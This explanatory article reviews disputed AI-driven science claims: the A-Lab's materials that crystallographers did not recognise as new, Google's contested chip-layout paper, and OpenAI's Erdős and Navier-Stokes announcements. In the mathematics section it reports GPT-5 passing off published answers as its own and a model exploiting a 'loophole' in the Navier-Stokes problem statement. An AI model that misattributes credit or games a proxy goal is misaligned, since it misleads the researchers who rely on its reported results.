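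Shao and colleagues have moved closer to their critics' view. In their first abstract, they suggested that training brought out useful reasoning the model had learned earlier. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they still report the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, but warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

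## The A-Lab: new materials that crystallographers did not recognise as new

In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported in Nature that the A-Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it had tried. Critics had only the graphs in a published supplement to work from, whereas anyone who doubted the baselines for Qwen could download the model and test it again. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026 Nature published an *Author Correction*, which lowered the count to 36 of 57 and dropped the claim that the compounds were new to science.

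### How the A-Lab chose and judged its targets

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. The calculations estimate a compound's energy and compare it with that of other compounds made from the same elements. If no mixture of those other compounds has a lower energy, the compound should be stable. According to the corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the team selected stable or very nearly stable compounds that the database marked as "theoretical". This label means a compound is missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of measured crystals. The team then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or a collection of published recipes, which left 432 candidates. It expected 146 of these to survive in air, and chose the final targets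 from those whose ingredients were readily available.

For each target, models trained on the scientific literature proposed ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. A neural network then identified the substances in the sample, and another program estimated how much of each there was. If the target made up more than half of the sample by weight, the lab moved on to the next target. Otherwise an algorithm suggested other ingredients or temperatures. The decision to move on or try again therefore depended on software interpreting the X-ray patterns correctly.

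### What a diffraction pattern can prove

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in every direction, so its atoms lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between repeating layers, and $n$ is a whole number. A scan of a powder produces a row of peaks plotted against the angle $2\theta$. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms are where in the cell, since atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

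Chemists cannot simply calculate the structure from the peaks, so they work in the other direction. In Rietveld refinement, they propose one or more crystal structures, calculate the pattern these would produce, and adjust details such as cell sizes and quantities until it resembles the measured one. A common measure of the remaining difference is

$$R_{wp}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}}-y_i^{\text{calculated}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}})^2}}$$

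where $y_i$ is the intensity at each angle and $w_i$ its weight. A low value means that the proposed structures can explain the pattern. Other structures may explain it equally well, so a chemist who claims a new compound also has to try the known ones.

The A-Lab automated this step with a program that had learned to reach a low $R_{wp}$ in few adjustments. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, the team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. That is little preparation for samples that might contain several unfamiliar substances with overlapping peaks.

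### Mg₃NiO₄, ordered and disordered

In many crystals, two elements share the same type of position at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. A crystal of table salt, for example, can have potassium in some of the sodium positions. The standard calculations cannot represent a position as three quarters magnesium and one quarter nickel, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, in which every position has a definite element.

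This can lead people looking for new materials to mistake a known compound for a new one. Chemists may have known a disordered compound for decades, while the database lists only a hypothetical version in which the same elements alternate regularly. That version counts as theoretical because nobody has made it. A lab that heats the right ingredients may well get the familiar disordered compound. The A-Lab's neural network was also trained on diffraction patterns from the ICSD, but it had no earlier experimental reports of the targets. It identified each target by a pattern simulated from the ordered structure, and the ordered and disordered versions often have very similar patterns.

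Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, shows how a chemist can tell an ordered compound from a disordered one. It has the same structure as table salt, with a cubic cell that contains four positions for metal atoms. In the predicted compound, nickel always occupies the position at the corners of the cube, and magnesium occupies the three at the centres of the faces. In the disordered version, each position has a 75% chance of containing magnesium and a 25% chance of containing nickel.

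Consider the layers parallel to one face of the cube. In the ordered version, a layer with one nickel and one magnesium atom per cell alternates with a layer that has two magnesium atoms. The pattern repeats every 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For X-rays from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, Bragg's law puts the first reflection at

$$2\theta = 2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1.541}{2\times 4.203}\right)\approx 21.1^\circ$$

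At this angle, waves from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step, so they subtract. A nickel ion has 26 electrons and a magnesium ion 10, which makes an average of 14 for a random mixture in these proportions. Using electrons as a rough measure of scattering strength:

$$\text{ordered: } (26+10)-(10+10)=16 \qquad\quad \text{disordered: } (14+14)-(14+14)=0$$

Both kinds of layer contain the same amount of oxygen, so its contribution cancels out. Therefore, only the ordered compound should have a peak near 21.1°. Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the A-Lab's pattern.

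The cell size also fits this explanation. In a random mixture, the cell size usually falls between those of the pure compounds, in proportion to the composition. The cell is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a mixture with three quarters magnesium should measure about 4.203, which is what the A-Lab reported. Chemists have studied these mixtures as catalysts for many years, and Szymanski and colleagues now cite a 1992 paper that describes making most of the series.

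Mg₃NiO₄ was not one of the 41 compounds in the headline count. The A-Lab had failed to make it, and the team obtained it by regrinding and reheating the powder by hand. But Leeman and colleagues found the same problem in compounds that were counted. If one oxide of zinc, nickel and antimony had been ordered, its pattern should have had a strong peak at 17.9°. The measured pattern instead matched the disordered version, which chemists had described in 2003.

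In other cases the X-ray pattern cannot show whether the material is new. MgTi₂NiO₆ is an ordered version of a known mineral-like compound in which magnesium and nickel share the same positions. Ordering them adds no new peaks and barely changes the heights of the existing ones. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's pattern with the known compound and 2% nickel oxide. The sample might still have been ordered, but showing this would have required unusually careful measurements and a direct comparison of the ordered and disordered models.

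### Four kinds of error

Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London led the critique, which appeared as a preprint on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the Nature article went online. The journal PRX Energy published a version on 7 March. The Nature article's supplement showed the patterns as pictures, without usable numbers, so the team traced the curves with digitising software. The software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so the team reconstructed these by adding the calculated curve to the difference curve. They acknowledged that this produced poorer data than the originals and did not present their own fits as definitive.

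They examined 43 compounds, including the two that the team had made by hand. Seven made up less than half of their samples. For the other 36, Leeman and colleagues counted the following errors, some of which affected the same compounds:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it proves nothing | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one that was predicted | 8 |
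| The prediction is ordered, but nothing shows that the sample was | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Five of the 24 compounds in the third row are oxides of lead, antimony and one other metal. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s, and the compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. For an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, the fit is poor and evidence of order is also missing. Leeman and colleagues explained its pattern much better as a mixture of two known compounds, which made up 65% of the sample, and two of the starting materials.

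Only one compound, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of the four errors. It may have been new when the A-Lab made it, but mineralogists described a natural version in 2023, after the team had submitted its paper.

The critique is strongest where a peak is missing or where known compounds clearly fit better. Where the ordered and disordered patterns are almost identical, it shows only that the A-Lab had not proved its claim. Leeman and colleagues say repeatedly that a different recipe might still produce the predicted compounds. Their conclusion that the lab discovered no new materials therefore relies partly on the rule that a good enough known explanation takes precedence over a new one. That rule is reasonable given how many compounds chemists already know.

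### What the authors conceded and what they defended

The correction appeared on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the original article. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers had raised concerns about the identification and novelty of the compounds. They said their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation", and that they had meant materials "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers for Nature checked this work.

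| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Last words of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The team removed one compound, an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron, because it had accidentally been in the training data. It judged four of the remaining 40 inconclusive because known substances had similar patterns, leaving 36. These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted in their table. A one-line summary at the top of the corrected article still says that the lab made 41 novel compounds.

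For the other 36, Szymanski and colleagues maintain that they could not fit the pattern satisfactorily without the target. They concede that many samples contained prominent by-products and that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively. But they say it usually identifies the main substance, which is all the A-Lab needs to choose its next experiment. They also count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, because the calculations cannot represent disorder. Under that definition, making the familiar form of MgTi₂NiO₆ is a success, even though critics regard it as an old compound.

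This defence is reasonable if the article is read as a demonstration of a robotic laboratory. The correction keeps the claim that autonomous systems can greatly speed up materials research, and the critics were themselves impressed by the robots and the recipes. The defence is less convincing as an account of the original article, which defined its targets as new to the lab but added in the same sentence that 52 of the 58 had "no previous synthesis reports, to the best of our knowledge". That is a claim about the scientific literature, and the corrected article no longer contains it.

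The new supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab originally reported making 36 of those 44 (82%), but only four of the 13 for which the supplement lists no earlier reports (31%). Leeman and colleagues had disputed the evidence for all four. The numbers are small, and a related composition is not always the same compound, but the difference suggests that the high overall success rate depended largely on materials close to ones that chemists had already made.

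None of the critics accuses the team of cheating. The team mentioned in the original methods section that it had used disordered structures where the ordered ones fitted badly. The A-Lab met its automated measure of success, but that measure could not show whether a compound was new.

### GNoME, MatterGen and checks for disorder

The A-Lab's targets had also been checked against predictions from Google DeepMind, whose GNoME project announced up to 2.2 million new stable crystals in 2023. These crystals are calculated, so the dispute is over whether they describe materials worth making. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were at once novel, credible and useful. Leeman and colleagues examined a small fraction of the database and found ordered versions of disordered compounds, as in the A-Lab's targets.

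The problem also arose with MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model for proposing new materials. To demonstrate the system, researchers synthesised one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) points out that the product was disordered. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that chemists had already made this disordered compound in 1971.

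Di Gianluca and colleagues tested 34 predicted compounds from three databases under a stricter definition of success. A prediction counted only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They melted the ingredients with an electric arc and compared ordered and disordered models with each sample's diffraction pattern. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into mixtures of other substances. Six formed a predicted structure, but two of those compounds were already known, and a third had a structure already known for the same three elements in different proportions. The other three were clear successes, or 9% of the compounds tested.

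The team had tried to exclude known compounds in advance, mainly by using the databases' labels, but missed several. One was in the ICSD, although the Materials Project listed it as theoretical. The A-Lab had relied on that label, so it was easy to mistake the compound for a new one.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also report the predicted probability that each target would be disordered, using a model that needs only the chemical formula. Nine of the ten disordered compounds had a probability above 50%. All eight targets that formed an ordered structure at the intended composition were at 20% or less. Five of these eight came from a list that the researchers had chosen because the model predicted order, so they are weaker evidence than the other three. Several other targets with a low probability never formed at all. But the check takes very little effort, and here it would have flagged most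 of the disordered compounds before the researchers melted anything.

Better predictions are possible within a well-understood family of compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and others, who tried to make 16 predicted compounds of one chemical type and obtained 15 with the ordered structure they expected. None of those compositions had appeared in the experimental literature.

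## Google's chip-layout paper: scrutiny that did not settle the matter

Specialists still disagree about whether the result of a Nature article on computer chip layout, published more than five years ago, holds. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that a Google system trained by reinforcement learning could lay out part of a chip in under six hours. They called the layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Researchers who tested Google's code found that human experts and a method from 1983 usually did better. The Google authors reply that these critics never ran the system as published. Nobody outside Google can repeat the original test, because the designs behind the main result belong to the company.

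### What chip placement involves

Engineers divide a chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain hundreds of macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and a million or more standard cells, the tiny circuits that do the logic. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A bad arrangement needs longer wires, which use more power and delay signals. It can also cause congestion, where too many wires have to pass through one area.

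The quality of a layout becomes clear only after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire. That takes far too long to do for each of the thousands of layouts a system tries in training, so Google's system minimises a quick estimate, the proxy cost:

$$R = \text{wire length} + \gamma\times\text{density} + \lambda\times\text{congestion}$$

To calculate wire length, a program draws the smallest rectangle around all the points a wire must connect and adds its width and height. If the points are at (10, 20), (40, 60) and (30, 10), the rectangle is 30 wide and 50 high, so the wire counts as 80. The program divides this by the width plus the height of the whole block and averages over all wires. Density is the average for the fullest 10% of squares on a grid, and congestion is the average of the worst 5% of values.

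The system places the macros one at a time, and a simpler program positions clusters of standard cells around them. The system receives a higher reward for a lower proxy cost. For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the system for 48 hours on 20 blocks of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. This pre-training was meant to let it apply what it had learned to blocks it had not seen. The test blocks also came from the TPU. The article included one public design, a small processor called Ariane.

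### What the critics measured

In January 2022, Google released code for the method under the name Circuit Training. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had released two important parts, including the proxy cost calculation, only as compiled programs that outsiders could run but not read, so the team worked out what the programs did and wrote open versions.

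The code also used different weights in the proxy cost from those in the article. Mirhoseini and colleagues had given both weights, γ and λ, as 0.01. The code used 1.0 and 0.5, and Google engineers advised the critics to use 0.5 for both. The choice of weights changes what the system optimizes. In the critics' runs on Ariane, the wire-length term averaged 0.106, and the two weighted terms averaged 0.528 and 1.047 before weighting. Wire length therefore makes up 12% of the cost with weights of 0.5, and would make up 87% with weights of 0.01.

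The main comparison was with simulated annealing, an old and simple method that Mirhoseini and colleagues had also used as a baseline. It starts from some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by $\Delta$, the method keeps it with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the run. A change that adds 0.02 to the cost survives 67% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 but only 2% of the time at 0.005. The method can therefore escape from a poor arrangement early on and settle into a good one later.

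Cheng and colleagues used three modern designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. These are some of their results for BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, after full placement and routing:

| Layout by | Wire length (m) | Power (mW) | Total signal lateness (ns) | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 36.8 | 4,627 | 1,041 | 1.021 |
| Simulated annealing | 30.9 | 4,524 | 1,840 | 0.921 |
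| RePlAce, an academic program | 33.0 | 4,592 | 6,723 | 1.346 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 1.022 |
| A human expert | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | 1.275 |

Google's system beat the human expert on proxy cost, the measure it optimises, but its layout needed 42% more wire and was worse on power and timing. Across all six tests, annealing had shorter wires than Google's system in five and a lower proxy cost in four, while Google's system had better timing in four. On 17 older academic designs, annealing had a lower proxy cost on all of them and shorter wires on 16.

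Random variation between runs does not explain the difference in proxy cost. On Ariane, 18 runs of Google's system averaged 0.893 with a standard deviation of 0.046, while annealing averaged 0.753 and hardly varied. Timing varied much more from run to run. In the main comparison on Ariane, Google's system had the best timing of any method, with a total lateness of 25.8 nanoseconds against 46.8 for the human expert, but over the 18 runs its total lateness averaged 65.3 nanoseconds.

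Cheng and colleagues also checked whether a lower proxy cost meant a better chip. They ranked 15 layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and compared that ranking with the ranking on each final measurement. The highest correlation was 0.257, for wire length, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 63% of pairs. For power and total lateness, agreement was close to chance. This is weak evidence, because correlations between unrelated rankings of 15 layouts have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The team also included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect.

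### The positions that came with the input

The critics found that Circuit Training expected every component in its input to have a position already. In their tests, commercial software supplied these positions. Circuit Training used them to group standard cells into clusters, which the Nature article did not mention. If the system needed a good initial layout, the commercial software was partly responsible for its results.

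To measure the effect, the critics made the positions useless by stacking all of Ariane's components on a single point. They tried three different points. The final wires were 7% to 10% shorter with the real positions.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) object that stacking everything on one point produces absurd clusters, and that the trained system never receives the initial positions. In their test on a TPU block, they skipped the step that used the positions and adjusted the clustering program to compensate. The wire length improved slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133, and the total lateness got slightly worse.

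Each side tested one design, and the two results are compatible. Bad positions can do harm, and a small change makes the positions unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues later ran a similar test on a newer version of the code and got a different result. Only their complaint about disclosure stands, since nobody could have reproduced the 2021 procedure from the article alone. Google documented the step in June 2022.

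### Markov's articles

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made much broader accusations in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that two independent evaluations had shown that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He concluded that errors substantially undermined the integrity of the Nature article. A later version of his paper appeared in the magazine Communications of the ACM in November 2024.

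The two evaluations were the San Diego study and *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished manuscript by a second group at Google. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote the manuscript without disclosing it, and that he held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. If so, "independent" was the wrong word for that manuscript, but this does not affect the San Diego data. A Google vice-president also used the word loosely, saying in 2022 that others had independently replicated the work. The replication that Goldie and colleagues describe was done by another team at Google.

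Markov also alleged cherry-picking, misreporting and probable data leakage. Goldie and colleagues deny all of this and say he gives no evidence. The San Diego tests mainly concern missing details and weak baselines, which do not amount to misconduct.

### Was it a fair test?

The Google authors mainly object that Cheng and colleagues did not pre-train the system. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. On Ariane, a system without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results that a pre-trained one produced in six.

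The critics had not tested the published method, and could hardly have done so, because the 20 training blocks were secret and Google had not released the trained model. Google's engineers had also written in the code repository that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the article. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the code on several examples, which the code had always allowed. But pre-training on other examples would not have reproduced the article's model.

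The second objection is about computing power. The San Diego team used 26 programs to collect training experience instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. Google's published training run on Ariane took 14 hours at 2.3 steps per second. The team's run managed only 0.9 steps per second, so they allowed 36 hours to compensate. They also cited a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommended a setting they could match with eight GPUs. This is a reasonable answer for Ariane, but it is less convincing for the two larger designs because every design got the same number of training rounds.

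The objection that training stopped too early is strong for those larger designs. Goldie and colleagues looked at the four training curves that the critics had published. The curves for BlackParrot and an even larger design called MemPool were still improving at the end, and the other two showed a strange jump partway through. Human experts had clearly beaten the system on BlackParrot and MemPool, but because of the unfinished training, that comparison was not yet reliable in 2023.

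Goldie and colleagues also point out that the tests used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, while Google's chips use 7 nanometres or less. Congestion sets in sooner at the smaller sizes, so they think the weights in the proxy cost should have been adjusted. The critics did try three sets of weights, though only on two of the old academic designs, and annealing did better each time.

The two sides also disagree about whether Google had approved the test. Cheng and colleagues cite two occasions in 2022 when Google engineers confirmed that the Cheng group's runs closely matched Google's. Goldie and colleagues say that these checks covered only training from scratch on Ariane, and that the engineers had raised concerns about computing power and the weights. Both accounts can be true. According to the critics, Dean told a conference in December 2022 that Kahng's laboratory had reproduced the results.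 The laboratory published its negative findings two months later.

### Layouts in production

Google has used the system in real products. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, as well as seven in Google's Axion processors. They say the company would never risk a multi-billion-dollar chip programme to support a research paper, and that the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the layouts.

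They also describe a comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, in which engineers ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's system came first most often, followed by human experts. It beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. If the system and a tool were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in 20, and one at least as lopsided as 15 to 1 would almost never occur.

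This and the rising numbers are good evidence that the layouts are useful to Google, but not that reinforcement learning was necessary, because the comparison did not include well-tuned simulated annealing. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because the designs are confidential and, according to Goldie and colleagues, the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons with their tools.

### The retest with pre-training

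In August 2024 Google released a pre-trained model, which removed the biggest obstacle to a fair test. Cheng and colleagues in San Diego used it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They doubled the training rounds, raised the number of collecting programs from 26 to 256 and added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's public version of Ariane.

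They still concluded that annealing and human experts did better than Google's system, and the differences were statistically significant. Two outside groups and one of the journal's reviewers repeated the annealing results. As of November 2025, the team knew of no published reproduction of the Nature claims by anyone outside Google.

The new tests partly support Google's claims about pre-training. The team built a design with 532 macros by copying Ariane four times. Google's system failed on this design when trained from scratch but produced a usable layout when pre-trained. Annealing still achieved a lower proxy cost and shorter wires with a fraction of the computing power. On the original Ariane design, training from scratch took about as long as starting from a pre-trained model, although Google researchers had reported a fivefold difference in a similar experiment.

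Cheng and colleagues list the criticisms of their first study and claim to have closed every gap, which is a slight overstatement. They still used half as many GPUs and collecting programs as the Nature authors, though they found that more collectors brought little extra speed. They also tested four copies of a small processor rather than a real block of that size, and none of their designs came from the TPU. Their annealing was stronger than before because they had added a technique from 1994. That is fair for testing whether reinforcement learning beats the best older methods, but less useful for judging the particular baseline in the 2021 article.

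Public evidence now favours the critics on that broader question. But it does not show whether the system beat Google's engineers on the company's own chip blocks in 2020, so nobody has established that the Nature article reported a gamed result.

### What Nature and the courts have on record

Nature had published the article with an enthusiastic commentary by Kahng, headlined "AI system outperforms humans in designing floorplans for microchips". Kahng expected the industry to try to replicate the work, and then tried to replicate it himself. He retracted the commentary after the replication attempts.

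In March 2022 the authors issued a correction to the article that pointed readers to the public code. On 20 September 2023 the editors added a note to warn readers that critics had questioned the performance claims and that an investigation was under way. A year later the editors removed the note, and the authors published an addendum with more detail about the method. At the same time, Google DeepMind named the system AlphaChip and announced the release of the pre-trained model in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

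Goldie and colleagues say that the investigation, which included a second round of peer review, found entirely in their favour. They quote a private email from a Nature editor saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Nature removed the note without retracting the paper, which fits this account. But Goldie and colleagues wrote the addendum themselves, so readers cannot learn from it which tests the reviewers considered or how they weighed them. The investigation also ended before the retest with the pre-trained model.

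Goldie and colleagues cite two court declarations, filed in California in June 2022. According to one, an internal committee decided that the experiments in *Stronger Baselines* did not support its conclusions. According to the other, a Google employee told an investigator that he suspected fraud in the research but had no evidence of it. Goldie and colleagues summarise this as an admission that he had no reason to believe fraud had occurred, which is stronger than the words they quote. Both declarations are testimony, not court findings about the science.

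### What would have decided it sooner

Releasing the trained model in 2021 would have helped most. The critics could have tested the system with pre-training from the beginning, which would have prevented the argument over tests that left it out. With complete, readable code, they would have found the initial positions and the different weights within weeks, and the San Diego team would not have had to reconstruct the proxy cost.

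The test designs are a harder problem, because a company can't publish the plans of its most important chip. Ariane was public but a poor substitute. All its macros are the same size, and when the critics randomly swapped them, the wires became only 16% longer, compared with 34% on BlackParrot. Because a random arrangement does so little damage on Ariane, the design can't distinguish good methods from mediocre ones very well.

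The critics' own 12-nanometre designs used a manufacturer's confidential technology, so they published those results only as ratios. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed 45-nanometre designs and never received them. All of the later study's code and data were published online.

Researchers inside Google had access to the TPU blocks and still disagreed. The *Stronger Baselines* group tested the system there and reported that annealing was better. Goldie and colleagues say the system beat that annealing when run with short scripts they gave the internal committee. They say they still don't know how the other group got its numbers. Outsiders would need both sets of scripts and the blocks to find out who was right.

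A neutral specialist could have run the tests under a confidentiality agreement, but many of the qualified people have a stake in the answer. Kahng was a senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to beat in the Nature article. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which uses AI to design chips. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $4 billion and cites the founders' work on AlphaChip as a reason investors reacted so quickly.

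## AI mathematics in 2025 and 2026: verified proofs that still needed mathematicians

An expert can check a mathematical proof without access to confidential chip designs, because the argument is on the page and the expert can follow it or find the step that fails. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI announced several mathematical results, some with formal proofs that a computer had verified. Mathematicians still had to determine whether the results were new and exactly what the proofs established.

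### Ten solutions that were already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks them as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. He also claimed partial progress on another eleven. According to The Decoder, he said the problems had been open for decades, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

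Bloom corrected them within hours. Dir.bg's *Учените разобличиха фалшив "математически пробив" на GPT-5* reports his explanation that "open" on his site means only that he knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in papers that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted his post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own, but OpenAI's staff, not the model, announced them as new.

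This was a gamed result, although probably nobody intended it. The ten problems were ones whose status could change from "open" to "solved", and finding a forgotten paper can change that status just as a new proof can. The A-Lab's developers had made a similar mistake with the label "theoretical", which meant only that one catalogue lacked the compound. GPT-5 had still been useful in finding the papers. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI could speed up research by finding and sorting scattered publications.

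In May 2026, OpenAI claimed to have an original proof disproving a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A much bigger claim followed in September.

### The Navier-Stokes problem and its four options

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model produced the proof in 88 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

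The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The prize problem concerns this version:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla\pi = f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $\pi$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ an external force such as gravity. The second equation rules out compression. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ describes how a fluid carries its own motion along. This can concentrate energy in ever smaller and faster swirls, while friction spreads the energy out again.

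Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time (Hindustan Times, *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*). The open question was whether it always stays smooth or whether the speed can become infinite somewhere in the flow within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem statement in 2000. It allows a solver to prove any one of four things:

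| Option | Space | External force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Any smooth force | The same as C |

Options A and C also require the starting flow to die away quickly at large distances, and C requires this of the force too. A and C could both be true. A blow-up without a force would refute A and prove C, because C allows a force of zero, but a blow-up that needs a force would prove C and leave A undecided.

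OpenAI's theorem proves option C. For every viscosity, some smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion so that its speed becomes infinite at time 1 while its total energy stays finite. The flow stays within a bounded region, so copies of it can be placed side by side in a repeating space. Duraiswami (2026) therefore notes in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* that the theorem addresses both C and D, but not the options without a force.

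### Choosing the flow first and the force afterwards

The proof starts from a flow that blows up, rather than from a force. It puts this flow into the left side of the equation and defines the force as whatever is left over. The difficulty is choosing a flow for which the force stays smooth even at the moment of blow-up.

A much simpler equation, for a single speed $u(t)$, shows the idea:

$$u' = u^2 - u + f$$

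The square makes a fast motion faster still, and $-u$ acts as friction. Take $u = 1/(4-t)$, which becomes infinite at time 4. Its rate of change is exactly $u^2$, so the leftover force is

$$f = u' - u^2 + u = \frac{1}{4-t}$$

This force also becomes infinite at time 4, so the example is worthless, because anyone can get an infinite speed by pushing infinitely hard. With $u = 1/(4-t) + 1/2$, the infinite parts cancel, leaving a constant force of 1/4. The speed starts at 3/4 and still becomes infinite at time 4.

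Without the force, a motion that starts at 3/4 slows down and dies away. (A motion that starts above 1 blows up in this toy equation with no force at all. For the real equations, nobody knows whether such a starting flow exists.)

OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex around an axis. Fluid spirals inwards and escapes along the axis, and in a ring around this core, rapid oscillations supply the momentum that the flow lacks. Its speed grows at most like

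$$(1-t)^{-1/2-h}, \qquad 0<h<\tfrac{1}{100}$$

This is barely faster than a rate mathematicians had already ruled out. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) cite earlier theorems that exclude blow-up at the rate $(1-t)^{-1/2}$ for unforced flows symmetric about an axis. A billionth of a time unit before the end, the extra factor $(1-t)^{-h}$ is at most 1.23. Constantin and colleagues say that decades of such results help tremendously in narrowing the search for a blow-up.

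### Does the proof answer the question mathematicians care about?

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American, 21 September 2026), Howlett describes option C as a loophole that OpenAI's model found and exploited. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the prize question is settled, but he told Howlett, "The most important problem is unsolved." Most experts think of the problem without a force and want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion.

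Three days before the article, Constantin and colleagues had posted their preprint on what happens without the force. They consider flows that share two features with OpenAI's construction: exact symmetry about the axis in a small core around the point of blow-up, and the same limits on the growth of the velocity's averages around the axis. They assume that the force is real analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine its values everywhere else. A force of zero is analytic, and so is a constant force such as gravity in the usual models.

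Their argument goes like this:

1. If the force is analytic, the velocity is analytic too, at every moment before the blow-up.
2. The flow is exactly symmetric in the core, so its symmetry must extend to the whole surrounding region.
3. A fully symmetric flow within these limits on speed cannot blow up, provided the force and its first two derivatives in space stay bounded. This is the hardest part of the proof.

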